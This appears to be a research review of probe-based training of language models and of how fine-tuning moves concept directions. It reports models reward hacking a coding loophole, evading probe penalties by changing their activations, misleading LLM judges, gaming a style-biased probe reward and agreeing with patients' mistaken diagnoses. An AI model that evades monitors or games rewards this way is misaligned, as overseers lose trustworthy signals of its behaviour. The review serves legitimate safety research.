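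### In the reward, read from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues trained a language model with a reward based mainly on probe scores from a frozen copy of the model, and they report 58 percent fewer hallucinations. Only 10 points of this reduction come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which influences what it writes next, and 13 come from the corrections fixing individual errors. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections produced about 31 percent fewer hallucinations.

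The trained model doesn't seem to have improved by making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer when no corrections were inserted, compared with 63.6 for the original model, and most of its benchmark scores hardly changed.

In a test with a single seed, the reward probes still worked on the model's activations after 360 steps of training. However, the model couldn't have raised its reward by changing its representations to evade the probes. The setup therefore can't support the conclusion, in a post by Prasad and colleagues about the work, that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations.

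*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen reader in the same way to score tasks that a model generates. It describes a less obvious failure, in which a probe can do well on held-out examples but give nearly the same score to every task the current generator writes, so the scores provide almost nothing to learn from.

### A good selector and a bad reward

A model can still find text that scores well for the wrong reasons when the reader is frozen. In a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on a puzzle where it combines a few given numbers to reach a target. After ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, a linear probe could predict whether an attempt would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.98. Picking the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

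They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward.

| Training step | Average probe score | Average score from an exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

For the first 20 steps the run looked like a success. A second run, which started from a model without the ordinary reinforcement learning, went wrong sooner, and its checker score fell from 0.30 to 0.17. A measure of writing style correlated with correctness at 0.32 in the model trained on correct answers, but at only 0.03 by the end of the second run. The probe had learned to rely partly on style. This did little harm when the probe chose among answers from a model that hadn't trained on its scores, but when its scores were the reward, the model learned to use that style in all its answers.

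In these runs, Yeung and Ramaswamy kept the probe's weights fixed but loaded the latest checkpoint of the model it read in each round, so side effects on the activations could also have influenced later scores. They also report that the probe's direction gained some influence over the output. Before this training, adding the direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. Afterwards, it gave an accuracy 8 points higher than a random direction, but they tested only about 100 prompts, so the difference is roughly one and a half standard errors.

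Two other designs avoided the collapse. One multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's, and the other used the probe only to choose which four of eight attempts to learn from. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1 percent with the first design and 59.8 percent with the second, compared with 58.3 percent without the probe, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both designs also need an exact checker, and probes are most attractive for tasks that don't have one.

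### In the reward, read from the model in training

Wong and colleagues tested the riskiest version of a probe reward, in which the probe reads activations from the model being trained. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 400 steps on difficult programming problems, in an environment with a loophole that let wrong code earn full marks. The probe used attention to combine activations from different tokens and had a small nonlinear layer. They trained it on examples of cheating from other settings and penalized every response it flagged.

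In most of the ten runs, the model still learned to use the loophole and ended slightly worse at solving problems properly than when it started. To find out how it avoided the penalty, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the same responses twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. A low score with the original model's activations means that the text alone is enough to keep the score low. If the score is lower only with the trained model's activations, training has changed the activations for the same text.

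In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write loophole solutions that the probe missed, and its activations changed only after such solutions had become common. By the end, the probe's score on the same text had fallen by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

These changes are large for a method that doesn't directly reward different activations for the same text. The order of events fits the self-reinforcing side effects described earlier, but Wong and colleagues didn't test that mechanism. They note that earlier studies found shifted representations when the probe dominated the reward or when training passed gradients through the probe, whereas in their experiments an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift them.

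Perhaps the loophole caused the change by itself, since a model that cheats routinely might come to represent cheating as normal whether or not a probe penalizes it. Two comparisons suggest that the penalty played a part. In one, Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them, which they call screening. Models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed, but the probe's score on the same text didn't fall. In the other, they penalized responses with a probe fitted to examples of this particular loophole. The penalty suppressed cheating well, but in new runs the probe's score on the same text still fell by 0.32. Neither comparison is perfect. Screening, for example, also changes which kinds of cheating the model practises.

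The examples for this second probe came from three training runs. When the researchers repeated those runs with the data in the same order, the probe's score didn't fall at all. This method is too expensive for normal use, because developers would have to complete a training run, let it go wrong, fit a probe to it and start again.

Models cheated less when the penalty made up more of the reward (a correlation of −0.65), but larger penalties were also weakly correlated with a larger drop in the probe's score on the same text (−0.24). With the strongest graded penalty, 40 percent of the runs degenerated into mostly wrong answers. Weak penalties failed because using the loophole still increased the total reward, even when the probe detected it.

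Random errors did much less harm than systematic ones. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random, and found that those with 70 or 90 percent accuracy worked as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, or better. The rewards show why. A loophole solution earns 3.5 points, and a monitor that catches 90 percent of them and deducts 3 points each time leaves an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time and earns

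0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. The model can't improve on the 0.8 by cheating differently if the errors are random. If the monitor always misses the same kind of cheating, that kind earns the full 3.5.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Activations that the probe reads | Text in training | Desired behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
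| Wehner and Fritz, penalty in the loss | Model in training | Fixed | None possible, since all the texts are toxic | Probes in the loss slightly worse, new probes fine |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Original model | Fixed | Milder replies | Less toxicity, probes still accurate |
| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Original model | Fixed | Truthful answers | Mostly honest |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Original model | Model's own | Truthful answers | Honest with an accurate detector or a strong KL penalty, otherwise undetected lies |
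| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | Model's own | Correcting or retracting false claims | Fewer hallucinations, probes still useful |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Copy reloaded each round | Model's own | Solving number puzzles | Higher probe scores, lower accuracy |
| Wong and colleagues | Model in training | Model's own | Solving hard programming problems | Cheating in most runs, lower probe scores on the same text |

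The probe reads the activations of the model being trained in only two of the seven experiments, so only these two could reward the model for hiding a concept in its activations. In both, the probe used in training got worse, though only slightly in the first. The successes with probes that read a frozen model are good evidence that the method can improve behaviour, but they are not much evidence of whether a concept would stay readable if training rewarded the model for moving it.

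Exploration explains the clearest contrast in the table, which is between DPO and GRPO in Cundy and Gleave's study. Good results from training on fixed text may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

The number of training steps can't explain why the studies' results differ, since Yeung and Ramaswamy's model failed within 100 steps and Prasad and colleagues' model did well for 360. But problems can appear late in a run, so a short run is a weak test of a probe. The number-puzzle model seemed fine at step 20, and in the programming runs the activations changed only after cheating had become common.

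### Whether an honest solution is within reach

Nanda gives a more general explanation in an essay on using model internals in training. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest path, so a probe has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well in training. If the model has the option of behaving as intended and doing just as well, breaking the probe only has to be harder than behaving as intended.

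The most direct evidence comes from a study by Wong and colleagues, including Nanda, that varied the difficulty of programming problems so that the model solved 20, 38 or 49 percent of them before training. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set but in only 60 percent of runs on the easiest, where it started about 70 steps later. Cheating was also less frequent on easier problems when a probe or another language model monitored the training. Since the effect also appeared without a probe, it shows that the model cheats less in general when honest solutions are easier, but not that the probe became harder to evade.

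A model may not learn an honest solution that earns more reward if that solution is hard to find. In another of their environments, the model answered medical questions and earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, or half a point for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested. Training still made the model more inclined to agree with patients' mistakes, presumably because agreeing is much easier than making a diagnosis.

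The same distinction may explain why Prasad and colleagues succeeded in using a probe as a reward and Yeung and Ramaswamy did not. A model can retract a doubtful claim without knowing the right answer, so a good response was nearly always available in the first study. Yeung and Ramaswamy's small model solved only about half of its number puzzles, and changing its style was easier than getting better at arithmetic. The comparison supports Nanda's claim but doesn't isolate the cause, because the studies also differ in model size, type of probe and additional rewards.

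Wehner and Fritz's penalty in the loss fits this explanation less well. The model couldn't change the toxic texts it had to predict, so it couldn't lower the penalty by behaving honestly, yet the probe mostly kept working. If training simply shifted all the activations, the easiest way to lower the penalty neither improved the model nor hid the concept.

Wong and colleagues combined easier problems, a lower threshold and screening, and cut agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points, back to the level of a model trained without the incentive. In a third environment, where the model wrote biographies and could get a higher reward by inventing facts, the same approach reduced fabrication by only 9 points. The probe detected 68 percent of the fabrications in its training data, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

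### Frozen and refreshed probes

Nanda's second claim is that regularly refitting a probe during training is riskier than keeping it frozen. Some evidence supports the reassuring half of this claim, that a new probe will probably work after training against a frozen one. New probes worked in Wehner and Fritz's experiments. They also worked in the harmfulness study, even though the old probe had failed there. Wong and colleagues measured a drop only for the probe in the reward, so cheating may still have been easy to detect along another direction.

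None of the experiments in the table refitted a probe during training, so they can't confirm the other half. Wehner and Fritz used ten probes in turn but kept all ten fixed. Yeung and Ramaswamy kept the probe fixed while the reader changed. The nearest evidence comes from smaller systems. In a toy network, a repeatedly refitted probe could barely read a feature at one layer. In the adversarial removal experiments, a new classifier could usually still find some of the targeted information, even though the adversary had adapted at every step.

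The repeated runs with the loophole-specific probe suggest that refitting may help. That probe was trained on the same runs, and it suppressed cheating without any drop in its score on the same text. This fits Nanda's expectation that an up-to-date probe makes training more effective, but it doesn't measure the downsides of refitting.

Refreshing a probe doesn't help if the text misleads every monitor. Wong and colleagues also trained models against a language model that judged the responses. In three of these runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34. The commenter on Nanda's essay guessed that the same is true of probes. If so, held-out probes are a better check for changed activations than for misleading text, which calls for an independent test of the model's behaviour.

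Researchers could test Nanda's claim by training two models that differ only in whether the probe stays frozen or is replaced every 100 steps. They would then fit new linear and nonlinear probes to both models on the same labelled texts and check by intervention that each model still uses the concept.

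## How ordinary fine-tuning moves concept directions

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations even when no probe is involved. A drop in a probe's score after training against it is therefore evidence of evasion only if ordinary fine-tuning would not have caused the same drop, so experiments with probes need this ordinary drift as a baseline. The size of the drift depends on the training texts and on how researchers measure it.

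### Separation after training on maths and code

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems and on programming problems. They trained each model with SFT on reference solutions and, separately, with RLVR. They then measured alignment in 15 ways, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or agrees with a user's mistaken opinion.

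The average absolute change in these measures was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. About half of SFT's changes were improvements. Part of the 1.53 may be noise, since some benchmarks have only 250 prompts.

To see whether the models had also changed internally, Elcock and colleagues tracked seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each one, they collected texts with and without the concept and averaged the activation vectors of each set at the last input token. They used the layer where the two sets were easiest to separate, and computed

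separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A ratio below 1 means that training brought the averages closer together. SFT did this for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while stereotypes and coordination changed little. After RLVR, the ratios stayed close to 1.

The ratio doesn't measure rotation. If the difference between the averages turns from (2, 0) to (0, 2), its length is still 2 and the ratio is 1, but a frozen probe that uses only the first coordinate can no longer tell the two sets apart. The ratio also doesn't account for the spread within each set. If training shrinks all activations by 13 percent, the ratio falls to 0.87 but a linear probe's AUROC doesn't change. If the difference shrinks by 13 percent while the spread stays the same, two bell curves that were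 four standard deviations apart end up 3.5 apart, which lowers the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993. Old probes can therefore fail after RLVR even though the ratios are close to 1, and they can still work after the moderate compression caused by SFT.

Across checkpoints, changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour, with magnitudes from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so these values are less certain than they look. The sign of the correlation also varied. Smaller separation went with worse behaviour for refusal but better behaviour for sycophancy and power-seeking. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction they extracted may represent the absence of the behaviour. That can't explain the sign, because swapping the two sets of texts leaves the distance between their averages unchanged. Perhaps a model that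 distinguishes less sharply between power-seeking and neutral options also has a weaker preference between them.

Behaviour can also recover while the activations keep moving. During SFT, some behavioural measures got worse early on and later partly returned to their starting values, but the model's activations kept getting further from the original ones. A behavioural test at the end of training would have missed much of that movement.

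Adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced both kinds of change. In the two models tested, individual benchmark scores shifted by an average of 4.68 points without a penalty and 2.29 points at the largest penalty weight, β = 0.5. In one of them, which was trained on maths, the separation ratio for refusal was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values. Constraining a model's output can therefore also prevent some of the change in its activations. The penalty pulls the model back toward its original behaviour whether SFT improved or worsened it.

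The comparison between SFT and RLVR is not clean. Each combination of model, task and method had a single run, SFT used a learning rate two to four times that of RLVR, and RLVR included a KL penalty. The penalty's weight was small (0.005), but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

### Training on the model's own samples

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) removed two of these problems in *RL's Razor*. They used no KL penalty in their main reinforcement learning runs, and they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At equal performance, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained with SFT.

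They also compared representations on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They took the dot products between the activation vectors of different paragraphs and measured how well training preserved the relationships between nearby paragraphs, with a score of 1 meaning that the relationships stayed the same. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT with similar accuracy on the new task.

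This measure also can't detect rotation, because rotating every activation vector in the same way leaves the dot products unchanged. The 0.56 therefore can't come from a rotation of the whole space, so SFT must have changed which paragraphs the network represents as similar. The 0.94 is compatible with a large rotation in addition to the small change it records.

SFT and policy gradients both follow only gradients of log π, so neither directly pushes the whole network to rotate. They differ in which texts they make more likely. For maths and chemistry, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the small model had to imitate those models' style. In reinforcement learning, the small model learned from its own answers.

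### Why the nearest solution is a reweighted original

Shenfeld and colleagues isolated this difference in a small experiment. They trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of a 4. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing.

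Many output distributions solve this task perfectly. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 as labels for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd digits. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded any label of the right parity, caused less forgetting than either SFT version at the same accuracy.

Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives these probabilities, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the odd digits:

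| Label | Original network | Original, restricted to correct labels | SFT that labels all even digits 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.11 | 1.20 |

The middle column keeps the original proportions and divides each correct label's probability by 0.9. No other perfect solution is closer to the original. Let p be the original distribution, S the set of correct answers, p(S) their total probability, and p_S the original restricted to them. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

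KL(q, p) = KL(q, p_S) − log p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p_S. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −log p(S), which is 0.11 here.

Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers produces exactly p_S. Shenfeld and colleagues show that policy gradients with a pass-or-fail reward push the model toward this distribution at each step, and they prove that training converges to the closest perfect policy under certain conditions. One is that each step fits the model fully, or nearly so, to the restricted distribution. Another concerns the shape of the set of policies the model can represent, and neural networks don't generally meet it.

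Real updates can depart from the theorem even in the simplest policy described earlier. The probabilities of likely answers grow faster than those of rare ones, so if one label starts at 0.30 and another at 0.10, the ratio between them rises above 3 to 1. The result is still much closer to the original than an arbitrary labelling would be, but it isn't the closest possible.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can target the closest solution directly. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the middle column's distribution for every image and fine-tuned a model on labels sampled from it. This model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In another run, they used SFT on data generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning, and got the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as with reinforcement learning.

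A further comparison on the chemistry questions gave a similar result. The researchers tested two methods that trained the model on its own samples. One also made wrong answers less likely, while the other only imitated correct ones, and both kept the model close to the original. Two methods that used text from other models, again with and without wrong answers to avoid, moved it further. The amount of drift therefore depends on the distribution of the training texts, and "SFT" and "reinforcement learning" are only rough labels for that distribution. A developer who fine-tunes on a model's own correct answers should expect less drift than one who fine-tunes on a stronger model's answers, although both would call it SFT.

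The explanation applies more directly to outputs than to activations. In the digit network, a curve based on the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variance in forgetting, while distances between activations accounted for 52 to 55 percent. In the language models, the curve accounted for 71 percent. The curve averages the KL divergence over the original model's outputs, whereas the theorem averages it over the trained model's. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they don't yet know why a larger KL divergence on the new task disrupts older abilities. A fully rotated network has a KL divergence of zero, yet every old probe fails on it, so low divergence can't by itself guarantee that concept directions don't move.

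### How little RLVR changes

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) used a measure that can detect some rotations. It found the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, before and after training, and measured the angles between the two sets. The angles were consistently small for models trained with RLVR and much larger for models trained with SFT. However, a concept can move within the set without changing these angles. For example, if toxicity and another strong feature swapped directions, the set would stay the same.

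They also tested whether training changed the network enough to alter how it responds to further changes in its weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the trained ones, a linear approximation predicts the trained model's logits as

z(θ₀) + ∇z(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This approximation uses only the gradient at the starting point. It works well if the network has mostly reweighted the features it already had, and badly if training has changed the features themselves. The KL divergence between the trained model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the four RLVR models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for the two SFT models.

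Different groups trained these public models with different amounts of data, so the size of the gap isn't a fair measure of the two methods. One of the SFT models is from the DeepSeek series that Tsatsos tested, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples. Two of the RLVR models started from that SFT model rather than an untuned one. Only one pair started from the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where SFT gave 17.9 and reinforcement learning gave 0.04.

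Nguyen and colleagues also found that 46 to 80 percent of weights stayed exactly the same after RLVR, compared with 70 percent in one of the two SFT models and 3 percent in the other. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that such unchanged weights came from bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that a small update can round to no change. When they repeated the training with more precise numbers, the models performed identically and the unchanged weights disappeared.

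Whether the drift stays small also depends on the task. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on problems it found hard and extended training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model gradually learned to solve problems that the original never solved, and it forgot how to solve some of the easy ones. RLVR therefore seems to change a model's features much only when the existing ones aren't good enough to earn the reward.

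### When weights and activations disagree

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this picture. The researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They analyzed the weight matrices instead of the activations, using singular value decomposition. This describes a matrix as a list of input directions, a matching list of output directions, and a strength for each pair, called its singular value. The strengths hardly changed during training, but the directions rotated by about 25 to almost 90 degrees. The curves for SFT and reinforcement learning overlapped.

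The match between the curves is less surprising than it looks, because reinforcement learning started from the SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues define the angles relative to the base model. If they also measured the reinforcement learning stage that way, its curve includes the rotation from SFT. These angles are also always sorted from smallest to largest, so the curve's steady rise doesn't show that weaker directions moved more.

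Two models can also be equally far from the original and still differ from each other in ways that affect accuracy. Jin and colleagues replaced the directions in the weight matrices of their Llama model after reinforcement learning with those from the SFT model. Its accuracy in a version of the game with changed card values fell from 16.2 to 10.6 percent. The same swap in the Qwen model lowered accuracy only from 19.8 to 19.0 percent.

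The singular directions of a weight matrix can rotate a long way while activations barely change. When two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change to the matrix is enough to turn their directions. For example, a matrix might have 1.001 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.001 to both zeros turns the singular directions by 32 degrees, but changes the output for an input vector of length 1 by at most 0.001.

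Two matrices might also rotate together so that their rotations cancel out, as Jin and colleagues discuss in an appendix. This is the earlier rotation argument applied inside a layer. If one matrix feeds directly into the next, both can rotate without changing the residual stream. This works for the value and output matrices inside an attention head but not for the hidden layer of an MLP, and the paper's example curves come from an MLP matrix. Jin and colleagues also argue that training tends to produce such rotations because they barely change the loss, but a flat loss has no gradient that would move the weights toward them.

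The opposite can also happen, because the residual stream adds up the contributions of many layers. If each of 20 layers shifts the stream by 1 percent of its length, the total shift is 20 percent when the shifts all point in the same direction and about 4.5 percent when their directions are random. Small, coordinated weight changes can therefore move a concept further than larger ones that cancel out.

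The same fine-tuning can seem to change a model's activations very little by one measure and much more by another. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks and found that the cosine similarity between its activation vectors before and after never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original model, the similarity between the lists of features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer.

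The cosine between two activation vectors can be high even if the representation of one concept has changed completely. Suppose an activation vector is (10, 1, 0), where the large first number is common to all texts and the second represents the concept. If the concept moves to the third number, the vector becomes (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.99, but a probe that reads the second number can no longer detect the concept. Tsatsos found that a few very large numbers in the residual stream dominated raw cosines and made them unstable, and so rescaled each number by its usual spread before measuring angles.

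The autoencoder, by contrast, can exaggerate small changes. It sets a feature to zero unless the feature exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a feature that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 disappears from the list, even though the activations have hardly changed. Chopra's 0.557 is therefore not a direct estimate of how much a linear probe would lose.

### Old probes on new versions of a model

The most direct test is to run an old probe on the fine-tuned model. Tsatsos did this with the probes for harmful requests described earlier. The table shows their AUROC on the main test set, along with the AUROC of new probes fitted to the fine-tuned models. The last two columns show how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated.

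| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old / new probe, distilled model | Old / new probe, chat model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.872 / 0.899 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 0.925 / 0.948 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 0.926 / 0.951 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 0.938 / 0.948 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

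New probes did slightly better than old ones in every case, so fine-tuning did make the old probes somewhat less effective. But the models had also become easier to probe, which offset most of the loss.

Rotations of this size can't hurt a probe much. By the earlier calculation with two bell curves, a probe keeps 82 percent of the separation after a rotation of 35 degrees. For the distilled Llama model, this would lower the AUROC from the new probe's 0.930 to 0.886, but the old probe scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent expected from the angles.

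The angle by which a concept direction rotates is a poor guide to how a probe's score is affected, because the probe's w usually doesn't point along the concept direction. Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0, 0) and w is (0.71, 0.71, 0), so the concept changes the score by 0.71. Rotating the concept direction 30 degrees toward the second axis raises this change to 0.97. Rotating it by the same angle toward the third axis lowers the change to 0.61, and rotating it away from the second axis lowers it to 0.26. The effect depends on how much the concept direction moves toward w or away from it.

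Thresholds carried over less well than rankings. The old probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the alarming-sounding but benign prompts mentioned earlier on the base models, and this share rose to 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones. But their AUROC for separating those prompts from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042. A developer who keeps an old probe after fine-tuning should therefore at least reset its threshold.

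Tsatsos also tried models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, their activation vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', the safety direction hardly rotated, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether probes still work after a model changes. These results are further evidence that drift is small, but they don't show that probes would still work after a longer or harder run.

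All of these tests used fixed prompts and labels, so they exclude one common cause of probe failure. Even with little drift, a probe can fail if two labels that agreed when researchers fitted it no longer agree in the new model's behaviour.

### Limiting rotation during SFT

If drift harms older abilities, developers could penalize it during training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a term to the SFT loss for each weight matrix W:

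λ · ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, and U and V contain its 768 strongest output and input directions. The term penalizes changes in how the matrix connects these directions, but not other changes to the matrix.

Despite its name, the penalty applies to changes in strength as well as rotation, and it restricts some rotations much more than others. At λ = 1, turning a single output direction of strength σ by 30 degrees toward another protected direction gives a penalty of 0.27σ². Turning it toward an unprotected direction gives only 0.02σ², because most of the change falls outside the protected part. The method still reduced the rotation of the strongest directions in most layers.

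The experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on maths and tested on six benchmarks outside maths. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on these benchmarks was 47.3 before training, 41.1 after ordinary SFT and 42.8 with the penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 54.1, 52.7 and 53.4. The penalty prevented about a quarter of the loss in the smaller Qwen model and half in the larger one. The Llama model improved under both methods. With the penalty, average maths scores were slightly higher in all three models, and training took 6 percent more GPU time.

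The average hidden states also stayed closer to the original model's. This is encouraging for probes, but it doesn't measure how well they work, because a uniform shift moves the average without affecting a probe's AUROC, and a concept can rotate without moving the average. For monitoring alone, refitting a probe is probably easier than constraining the whole training run. A constraint would be more useful when developers have no trusted labels for the new model.

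### Tasks that reward what the model rarely does

The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Elcock and colleagues ran RLVR for 150 or 200 steps. The tasks were mostly maths, code, science questions and games, where the rewarded answer was the correct one. There is little reason to expect that learning to solve equations would change how a model represents deception or harm.

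Training that rewards misconduct could move a model further than ordinary fine-tuning does, even without a probe. A model that always earns the reward must have a KL divergence from the original model of at least −log p(S), where S is now the set of rewarded replies. If the original model earns the reward 35 percent of the time, as on moderately hard problems, this minimum is about 1. If the reward requires cheating that the original model does only once in 10,000 replies, the minimum is 9.2. Training the model on its own samples would still favour a solution close to the original, but the closest one would be much further away. The longer runs by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that features start to change when a model has to learn something it could rarely do before.

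Average drift is also a poor measure of how much any one concept's direction has moved. A training run could leave the representations of Wikipedia paragraphs almost unchanged and still move the few directions that distinguish honest from dishonest replies. Such drift may account for part of the fall in the probe's score in the previous section's programming experiments. The baseline for a run like those is a second run that rewards the same misconduct for just as long, but without the probe in the reward. The same frozen probe is tracked on the same fixed texts in both runs.
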